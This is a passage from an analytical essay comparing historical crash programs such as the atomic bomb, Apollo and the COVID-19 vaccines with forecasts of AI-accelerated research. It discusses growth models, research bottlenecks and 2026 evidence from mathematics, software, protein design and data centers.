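| COVID-19 vaccine, January to December 2020 | 11 months | 20 to 48 months | 1.8 to 4.4 | Usual delays put back; mumps vaccine | Moderate |

The upper figure for the bomb comes from Levin and Maas, who define a "sprint" as an effort that shortens a path of more than a decade to about 3.5 years. They were describing a kind of program, not measuring one. The radar row has the loosest basis, since "several years" is vague and British laboratories would have kept developing microwave sets anyway.

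Most of the lower figures lie between 1.2 and 1.8. They deserve more trust than the upper ones because they tend to come from comparisons of nearly identical jobs. They are also conservative for the bomb and the Moon landing, because each needed a government willing to pay for it. Without the war or the rivalry with the Soviet Union, either might have waited for decades, so the crash program may have mattered more for making the project happen at all than for speeding up the work.

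### Crash programs that failed

The seven programs in the table all reached their goals, but several other well-funded efforts failed or stalled.

| Program | Goal | Outcome | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1946–1961 | A bomber that could stay aloft for days | Canceled after about $1 billion | Physics, then demand |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | A cure, which some supporters expected by 1976 | Slow progress, no general cure | Insight |
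| HIV vaccine, from 1984 | A vaccine ready for testing in about two years | No licensed vaccine four decades later | Insight |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | Something like general machine intelligence | Ended after about $1 billion | Insight, and computing power |

The nuclear-powered aircraft faced the clearest physical obstacle, the weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor. Enough shielding left a plane with little capacity for anything else. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and a modified bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered the plane. Meanwhile, long-range missiles and aerial refueling provided most of what the Air Force had wanted from a nuclear plane. When President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before he asked for the Moon landing, he told Congress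 that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

The National Cancer Act of December 1971 greatly increased research money at a time when biologists did not know how a normal cell becomes cancerous. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from normal cells. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. The money helped produce this progress, partly by paying for the missing biology, but it came much more slowly than the act's supporters had promised.

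In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. HIV changes quickly and hides its genes inside the patient's own cells, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so designers have had no successful immune response to copy. The coronavirus was easier in this respect because most patients recovered. The best result from a large HIV vaccine trial, in Thailand in 2009, was about 31 percent fewer infections. Each failure took years to discover because a trial had to collect enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked.

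Levin and Maas blame the failure of the Strategic Computing Initiative on timing. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, believed that artificial intelligence was ready for a large engineering effort when researchers' understanding of intelligence was still primitive. The computers of 1983 were also far too slow for the learning methods that later worked.

These four failures are famous, as are the successes, so counting them gives no success rate. They do show that the speed-ups in the table apply only if a program reaches its goal. A program that would save five years if it worked, and had a 60 percent chance of working, would save three on average. The successful programs also included failed approaches. Chemists never made synthetic penicillin in useful amounts, the first hydrogen bomb concept was unworkable, and the wartime centrifuge broke down. Penicillin and the atomic bomb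 arrived on time because other routes were already under way.

Three of the four stopped at least partly for lack of insight, and the hydrogen bomb might have too if Ulam and Teller had not found their idea in 1951. By contrast, the atomic bomb's planners in 1942 and NASA's planners in 1961 could already list the problems they had to solve.

### Starting earlier or going faster

A program can reach its goal sooner by working faster or by starting earlier, and the speed-ups in the table measure only faster work. For 35 months, from October 1939 to September 1942, the American bomb program received less than 1 percent of its total funding. The Soviet program also had low priority for about 35 months, from September 1942 to August 1945.

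The United States began its crash program 14 months after the British report reached Bush in July 1941. If it had begun that July and the work had still taken 34 months, the first bomb would have been ready in May 1944. Starting on the actual date and working twice as fast would have taken 17 months and produced a bomb in February 1944. The earlier start would have saved 14 months, nearly as much as the 17 saved by doubling the speed.

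The late start probably delayed the project by less than 14 months. In July 1941 nobody had run a reactor or seen plutonium, and chemists did not isolate a visible speck of it until August 1942. Some of the work would have had to wait for those results. According to the Department of Energy's history, the essential pieces, including money and access to the president, were in place by January 19, 1942, when Roosevelt returned Bush's report with his approval. Groves took over eight months later. The late start therefore delayed the project by at least several months and perhaps a year.

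The bomb program could have saved more time if the groundwork had gone faster. Popp and colleagues point out that small groups did this work largely on their own initiative, and that Frisch and Peierls needed only a few days to calculate how much uranium a bomb required. In the United States, the Uranium Committee moved so slowly that the physicist Ernest Lawrence began campaigning for a faster pace early in 1941. Bush, worried about security, had barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, although refugees such as Fermi and Leo Szilard were among those who understood the problem best.

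The estimated speed-up is also smaller when measured from an earlier starting point. The bomb took 79 months from the discovery of fission in December 1938. Using the table's estimates for the last phase, the same period would have taken 93 to 165 months without a crash program, so the whole effort was only 1.2 to 2.1 times faster. The speed-ups for Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccines would also shrink, because NASA had ordered the F-1 engine 28 months before Kennedy's speech and NIH had worked out how to stabilize a coronavirus spike years before the pandemic.

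## Whether the precedents apply to research done by AI

The crash programs could pay for more builders, copper, test stands and factories, but they could not hire many more first-rate scientists. Research took about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, and by late 1941 the OSRD's work already involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists. AI would add the cognitive labor those programs lacked, but would leave plants, experiments and clinical trials as they are. The wartime record shows which steps still take time when money is plentiful, so it applies to AI research only for steps that more thinking can't shorten either, such as the weeks a body needs to make antibodies.

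People who accept that AI may do most of the thinking in research still disagree about how much faster research would go. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates that under some assumptions even infinitely capable AI would speed up a field by only 44 percent. Much of the gap comes from how they treat duplicated work and whether they assume thinking can make up for missing equipment.

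### What a hundred times the researchers would do

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an equation that economists use to describe research. Let A be the level of technology and S the amount of research effort, counted in human researchers or the equivalent in AI. Then

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β,

where α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. People working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, so twice as many researchers do not make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, since people tend to find the easy ones first.

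They set λ at 0.75, following a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At a given level of technology, 100 times as many researchers then work about 32 times as fast (100^0.75), and going ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as many researchers (10^(1/0.75)). To keep up that tenfold pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find, research effort must also grow by 40 percent a year, to about 620 times its starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a much larger increase. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the human total. That ten-millionfold rise would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten, according to the equation.

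Nobody knows λ precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that it is above 0.5, and other work suggesting that it may be near 1 for AI, because some of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from recruiting less able people as research expands. A hundredfold increase in researchers would make research 10 times faster if λ is 0.5 and 100 times faster if it is 1.

In a footnote they try a harsher assumption, which does more damage than any plausible value of λ. Suppose that a growing population of AI researchers takes the easily divided tasks first. Later additions find less and less to do, until nearly everyone is waiting for experiments that must follow one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this by making progress rise with the logarithm of effort instead of a power of it. They set the two versions to agree about the effect of a small increase today. If effort rises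 to m times its present level, the logarithmic version works out to

speed = 1 + 0.75 × ln(m).

The table compares the two versions and leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas.

| Research effort, multiple of today's | Speed with the power of 0.75 | Speed with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 10 million | 178,000 | 13 |

If growth rises with the logarithm of effort, ten million times the effort raises it from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear," especially once ideas also get harder to find. They should probably concede more, because effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the average speed over the ten years is about 7 times the starting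 speed, which makes 70 years of progress before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

The data cannot show which curve is right. Bloom estimates that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, and both curves extrapolate from that growth to a ten-millionfold increase.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the logarithmic version to Phil Trammell, an economist now at the research organization Epoch AI, who has since proposed an actual ceiling. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a robot factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test several improvements, one after another. Existing tools limit how many researchers can work usefully at once, and better tools raise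 that limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes in parallel.

If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, but later. If it only keeps pace with ordinary growth, AI speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and he knows of almost no measurements of the limit. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

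The hydrogen bomb program seems to have reached a point in 1950 where adding people would not have sped it up. By Bethe's account, nobody had a fruitful problem to give them in the year after Truman's decision to pursue the bomb. About five weeks after that year ended, two men signed a report that gave Los Alamos enough useful work for a large staff again.

### Whether thinking can replace equipment

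The equation so far counts only thinking as research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a version with physical inputs, where effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, with C for thinking and P for laboratories, equipment and manual work. The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labor. If P stays fixed, 100 times the thinking gives 11 times the speed instead of 32. Going ten times as fast takes 80 times the thinking, and holding that pace for a decade takes about 7,400 times, compared with 620 without physical inputs. To be safe they assume 10,000, which is still far below the ten million in their conservative scenario.

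In this version, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, so progress has no maximum speed. Jones instead treats research as a long list of tasks and assumes that the badly done ones hold back the rest. How strongly they do so depends on a parameter, θ. At θ = −1, the tasks combine like the parts of a computation in Amdahl's formula, and progress has a maximum speed.

Jones's ceiling is higher than Amdahl's because a research team can move its budget. Suppose AI makes some tasks instant and free, and the remaining tasks used to take a share s of the budget. Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speed-up of 1/s. Jones assumes the team also moves the saved money to the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1/s and raises the ceiling to 1/s². This assumption is sound if more money can speed up those tasks, for example by building more instruments. If they consist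 of waiting, the extra money does nothing and the ceiling falls back to 1/s.

The table applies both ceilings to Jones's examples, in which a third of the budget goes to equipment and other non-labor costs. The last row combines two of his assumptions.

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of the budget left, s | Ceiling if money can hurry the rest | Ceiling if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the equipment's tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
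| All of the equipment's tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All of the equipment's tasks and 25% of the humans' | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All of the equipment's tasks and 90% of the humans' | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |
| Half of the equipment's tasks and 90% of the humans' | 7/30 | 18 | 4.3 |

The range is so wide that the model is more useful for identifying what matters than for forecasting. The speed-up depends much more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how well it does them. At θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible, however capable it is. The 225 in the fourth row depends on AI replacing microscopes and particle accelerators as well as people.

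Jones has some evidence for θ = −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ by comparing teams of people in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found it negative in every field and typically near −1. Teams of machines may combine differently. Jones also points to a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. Computers have made that part of economics almost infinitely fast, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

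The same uncertainty affects research on AI itself, which needs computers for its experiments, though not laboratory animals or chemical plants. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. In the baseline model, they substitute for it easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, they hardly substitute at all, so more thinking without more computers would achieve little. Which model applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies training data and the computing power that runs the AI researchers as other inputs that might run short.

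### The speed of the outside world

Jones took his question from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how quickly. Amodei imagined millions of AI researchers, each more capable than a Nobel laureate and thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He listed what would hold them back: the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. Smarter researchers would face the same shortage, though they might get a larger accelerator built sooner.

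Even so, Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, in the 1980s but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on each other, so many researchers could work on them at once.

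Dario Amodei does not expect AI to produce 100 years of progress in one year. Experiments take time, new instruments take time to build, and researchers have to repeat both a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by logic. In a reply on a web forum, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find more ways around them over time.

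The pace of physical work depends in large part on how fast things can be built. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth in industry will start later than growth in AI ability and at first be slower. They expect a later start because companies have far more data on office work than on manual work, and because software can do office work without a physical body. They expect slower growth at first because a company that has trained one capable AI can run millions of copies at once, but would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

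Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI would at first direct human workers. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better-run firms might triple output, and moving office workers to manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. Robots that build robots would come next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast these robots could multiply by comparing the value of what factories make with what the factories cost. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and machines each year, so it could in theory copy itself in two years. Running day and night under better direction might shorten that to a year or less. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

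In the winter of 1944–45, Groves also expected new enrichment plants to take about a year, even with priority for labor and materials. His thermal diffusion plant began operating within months, but it was simple and drew its steam from an existing power station. Better decisions about where to build and what to build first can save much of a year, even if construction itself goes no faster.

### What better thinking would have changed

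The history of the atomic bomb strongly supports Amodei's view of discovery. Fermi's group was splitting uranium atoms in 1934 without knowing it. That same year, as Ord mentions in a footnote, the German chemist Ida Noddack proposed that the atoms were breaking apart. She offered no proof, and her paper had little influence. Laboratories had the good chemists and small neutron sources needed to check her idea. A large supply of patient, well-read researchers could plausibly have found fission years before Hahn did.

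In the six years before the news of fission, only two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. After the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Some insights are hard only until an earlier discovery is made, so a million thinkers cannot start on all of them at once.

Levin and Maas used the same period to argue that money cannot speed up a field until its problems have been identified. They call the later stage, when a government could reach the goal with a huge engineering effort, the "runway". More thinking by AI might bring the runway closer, which more money could not have done in 1932. They also allow that some fields may never have a runway, because a single late insight makes the goal reachable with existing equipment. In 2020 they judged that general AI had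 probably not reached its runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. The largest now spend far more than that.

Once the bomb program was under way, the gain from better thinking would have been smaller. Suppose Groves had received correct drawings for the Hanford reactors, the chemical plants and the plutonium bomb in December 1942. He would still have had to build the plants and make the plutonium. Workers began the first reactor in February 1944, and Los Alamos had about one bomb's worth of plutonium by May 30, 1945, nearly 16 months later. Counting from DuPont's order to start, which includes the year spent preparing the site and waiting for blueprints, the wait was 30 months. The real program took 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test, so at the building speed of the time, perfect knowledge would have made it between 1.1 and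 2.1 times as fast.

Perfect knowledge in December 1938, and a government ready to act on it, would have saved much more time. The bomb took 79 months from the discovery of fission. Building it in the same 16 to 30 months, starting from that discovery, would have been 2.6 to 4.9 times as fast. This calculation ignores the possibility that better physicists would have designed a reactor that was quicker to build. It also assumes no delay in getting materials and labor, such as uranium metal and construction workers, who were scarce at Hanford.

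Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that almost nobody has made this kind of estimate for a technology that does not exist yet. It recommends choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then working out how long the job would still take. Epoch AI's staff could name only one public example, Damon Binder's design for solar power equipment that robots could double in weeks.

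Jones's model gives a lower figure for the bomb than the Hanford dates allow. If research took 8 percent of the money, making all of it instant and free would leave 92 percent, and 1/0.92² is only 1.18. But the model assumes a fixed list of tasks, and good ideas change the list. Someone who knew in 1942 that the plutonium route would work could have left out the three enrichment plants, which took about half of the project's money. Physicists missed the value of fast neutrons for two years, and managers were late to link the enrichment plants. Both groups lost time because they lacked ideas that cost almost nothing. Ord gives the wartime centrifuge as another example, since its designers never rethought its basic form.

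Skipping the enrichment plants would not by itself have produced the bomb sooner, since plutonium was being produced on a separate schedule. It would have freed builders for Hanford, where labor was short. The hydrogen bomb is a similar case, because a better idea would have removed one constraint and left others. If Teller and Ulam had found their concept in 1947, they would still have needed fission bombs and computers that arrived several years later.

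Much less of the work on the COVID-19 vaccines was thinking once the pandemic began. Moderna and NIH fixed the sequence of their vaccine in 3 of the project's 343 days, so AI that designed it instantly would have saved those three days. But the fast design depended on earlier work on the MERS virus, and more researchers could have done that kind of work sooner and for more viruses.

Better vaccine design can still shorten a trial indirectly. By the formula used for the COVID-19 trials, a company that plans for a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy needs about 150 cases to rule out an efficacy of 30 percent. If it could count on 95 percent efficacy, it would need only about 12. With 30,000 volunteers and infections at the rate seen in Pfizer's placebo group, 12 cases would take about four days to accumulate, compared with 48 days for 150 cases. Amodei argues more generally that trials of very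 effective drugs go faster, and that much of the slowness of medicine comes from testing drugs that barely work.

He also says that the mRNA vaccines should have taken about two months to approve instead of nine. That is hard to reconcile with the schedule, because the required safety follow-up and the wait between Pfizer's doses together took 82 days. Regulators could have asked for less, and some people argued that they should have. Some of the time was also procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA must announce a meeting of its advisers at least 15 days ahead. Only a change in the rules, not more money or intelligence, would shorten that notice.

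In developing the F-1 engine, by contrast, Rocketdyne got its answer from about 2,000 full-scale firings, and thinking did not replace testing. But the idea of setting off a small bomb inside the chamber made each firing far more informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same on a larger scale. They argue that if experiments are scarce, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and analyzing them.

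### Fields that need no experiments

Progress may therefore speed up most where researchers have nothing to wait for. In pure mathematics, for example, a computer can pose the problem, search for an answer and check it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts of results. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, expects that once thinking is no longer scarce, science will run short of good choices of question, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions willing to take responsibility for decisions.

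He acknowledges the objection that capable AI should also become good at choosing questions and checking claims, which would ease those shortages too. He replies that reasoning alone cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. This seems right for measurements but less certain for choosing questions and checking claims, since earlier measurements often contain more information than anyone has noticed, as the uranium experiments of 1934 did.

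MacAskill and Moorhouse defend their forecast by arguing that the total rate of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could deliver a century's worth in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. But Jones thinks slow fields count for more and more in the economy, because as some goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the ones that have not. He calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

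For projects with a single goal, the crash programs support Jones's argument. NASA could not land on the Moon with a finished rocket and an unfinished lander, and Los Alamos could not detonate a bomb without uranium, even with a finished design. The programs are much weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because each had one goal, while a civilization can put its effort wherever progress is easy.

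Laboratories may also become easier for AI to use. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes services that let software order a physical experiment the way a program calls a function. It suggests that each discipline's speed will depend on how much it can reduce delays in checking results. DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories work best where samples and procedures are standard, and help less where researchers depend on a unique observation or a very large machine.

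He gives an example of what happens otherwise. AI agents propose ten thousand materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut the list to forty. The program makes six of them, but the instrument's schedule has room to measure only two. If the agents proposed a million materials, the two measured might be better, but there still wouldn't be time to measure a third. That would take a second instrument, which the program would need money to buy.

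## Which steps now limit research done with AI

AI has already made some kinds of thinking easy, so people can now observe what limits research as well as model it. The 2026 evidence comes from fields that depend on the physical world to different degrees. Mathematicians need almost nothing from it, programmers need users, and protein designers need laboratories.

### Mathematics and theory

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published on October 6 solved 372 open problems, under 10 percent of those it had given its model. The rest still needed the right ideas, not experiments, and a better model may solve more of them. Fortnow thought that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

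Twenty days later OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the response shows how quickly a field can absorb such a result. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of rules that each involve three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's method needs about 2 to the power n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The factor multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

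| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 16 | An internal Claude model finds the core of a similar algorithm at Anthropic |
| October 26 | OpenAI announces its refutation |
| October 27 | Pasin Manurangsi posts a weaker hypothesis to replace the old one |
| By October 28 | Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler proofs |
| November | A group at MIT shows how to repair many of the results that relied on the old hypothesis |

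The first date comes from Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Fortnow described the simpler proofs in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch.

Theorists had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems were hard by translating 3-SAT into each of them. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that Manurangsi's replacement is equivalent to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Most of the old results still hold under it in a slightly weaker form. For example, the old hypothesis implied that the time needed to find a loop visiting every point of a flat network once must grow roughly like 2^√n, where √n is n^0.5. The replacement rules out exponents of n^0.49, n^0.499 and every other fixed power below one half, but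 it allows an exponent slightly smaller than √n, such as √n divided by log n. The replacement is unproved, so another algorithm could refute it.

Checking was also quick. OpenAI supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post by Fortnow on Computational Complexity, explains why results about whole classes of problems are so hard to put into Lean. Even a step that every theorist considers obvious, such as the fact that a machine can compare strings of bits quickly, takes a long formal argument. One of the October 6 results, on whether randomness saves memory, was of this kind and had no Lean proof when Fortnow drafted the post, but OpenAI had released one by the time he published it on October 15.

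People take longer to understand a proof than computers take to check it. Some theorists complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow replied that people write messy first versions too, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help. As a graduate student, he once checked every step of a difficult proof, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. Slow human reading limits research only if a person has to understand a result before anyone can build on it. An AI that builds on its own theorems would not have to wait, but people would then be relying on mathematics that none of them understood.

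Universities also have to decide whom to hire when candidates can produce papers quickly with AI. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them.

AI's refutation settled a question that had been open for 27 years, but it has had no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) found that methods of this kind cannot beat the best older algorithm on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. That number has about 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new approach will never beat the standard method in working 3-SAT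 software.

### Software and security

Far more code is now being written than released to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Applied to these figures, Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the work other than coding limits releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other work, such as testing and deciding what to build, did not speed up, a 30 percent rise in releases would imply that the other work had taken about 64 percent of the effort. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. But 2.8 times as fast is a gain of 180 percent, the top of a range, and a smaller gain would imply a smaller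 share for the other work. Some of the extra code may also have gone into larger releases, or into projects that nobody meant to release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. One determined employer could therefore get more changes through its own process without an obvious loss of quality. But code changes are an intermediate product, and the study does not show that customers got twice as much from them.

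In computer security, AI finds flaws much faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of the total had been fixed. A maintainer has to confirm each flaw, write a repair, and make sure the repair breaks nothing else. At the time of the count, maintainers had had little time to deal with the latest reports.

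Larger organizations can work through a backlog faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). This suggests that the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to change the code. AI can already write many repairs. If maintainers came to trust it to test and install them too, the backlog could shrink quickly, so the 2026 figures are weak evidence of how long it will last.

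### Protein design

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. For each of the five targets, laboratory tests found evidence of designed proteins binding, or attaching, to it. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

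At that rate a laboratory has to make about nine designs for each success. If the designs succeed or fail independently, it needs 26 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one binder. It can test all 26 side by side, so the low success rate adds more to the materials and equipment needed than to the time. Making the proteins, measuring them and using the results to design the next batch take the time, because they have to happen in sequence. A protein that binds is only a candidate drug, which still has to pass tests in animals and trials in people.

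OpenAI's model solved a similar share of its mathematics problems, but software can reject a wrong proof much more reliably than it can reject a bad protein. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a study of the protein-design program BindCraft in which many candidates that passed screening by a leading structure predictor failed in the laboratory. Predictors are weakest on the flexible loops that antibodies use to grip their targets, partly because biologists have measured too few of these loops.

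Ding agrees with DeBardeleben that as AI makes thinking abundant, science will run short of experiments and reliable evidence. Researchers make the shortage worse by leaving failed experiments out of their papers, so AI models learn mostly from successes. To show how useful records of failures can be, Ding gives the example of a model trained on both successful and failed attempts to make materials. It chose conditions that worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for human experts.

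Some measurements can be divided into many parts and done in parallel, so more money can speed them up. Ding mentions one project that measured the stability of about 776,000 proteins under the same conditions, and another that collected chemical data on about two million RNA sequences. Ding proposes an "Information Manhattan Project" to connect automated laboratories and record every result, including failures. Nobody has yet shown how much such a network would speed up discovery.

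### Data centers

Companies are building data centers for AI on a larger scale than any of the earlier crash programs. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). If that covers the five years from 2026, it comes to about $800 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at about 0.4 percent of US GDP.

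The American share is harder to estimate. The economist Jason Furman calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes to imports, which do not count toward GDP, so the spending is probably more than 0.6 percent of GDP. But companies are building the data centers mainly to sell AI services, and only part of the computing goes to research.

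The IEA expects several shortages to limit growth even with this much money. Data centers are waiting for connections to the electricity grid, and there is too little memory, power equipment and capacity for chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. A data center needs all of these, so it cannot open until the last one arrives, just as the invented pump firm had to wait for its transformer. Planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead.

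Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The IEA projects that under governments' stated policies they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with use growing nearly 16 percent a year. The increase would equal the output of about 59 one-gigawatt power stations running continuously, and AI would account for about three-quarters of it.

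These delays resemble those at Oak Ridge and in the vaccine factories of 2020, where managers had money but waited for parts. A wartime government could decide whose order came first, but today's companies bid against each other for the same equipment, so part of any extra spending goes to higher prices. None of the shortages is a physical limit. Manufacturers can ease them by building more factories, but that takes time.

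The electricity figures set only a loose limit on how much thinking AI can do. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, and 16 percent more electricity would provide very little of that growth. The rest would have to come from more efficient chips and programs, or from computers that now do other work. Without knowing how fast efficiency will improve, we cannot tell from the IEA's projection how many AI researchers the data centers of 2030 could run.

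### The Genesis Mission

People have compared the Genesis Mission, a US government program to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). That would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Scientific productivity has no agreed unit, so it will be hard to tell whether the program has succeeded.

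*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported in mid-December that the department had announced its first awards, $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own national laboratories. An open competition for $293 million took longer. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026) announced the 278 winning projects on July 22, eight months after the order. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

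The competition drew more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), so the department accepted about one in eighteen. Winners still had to negotiate their awards before receiving money, while the wartime OSRD could review a project and send a letter of intent within a week. In October the department announced 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase projects, and put the first-year total at 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

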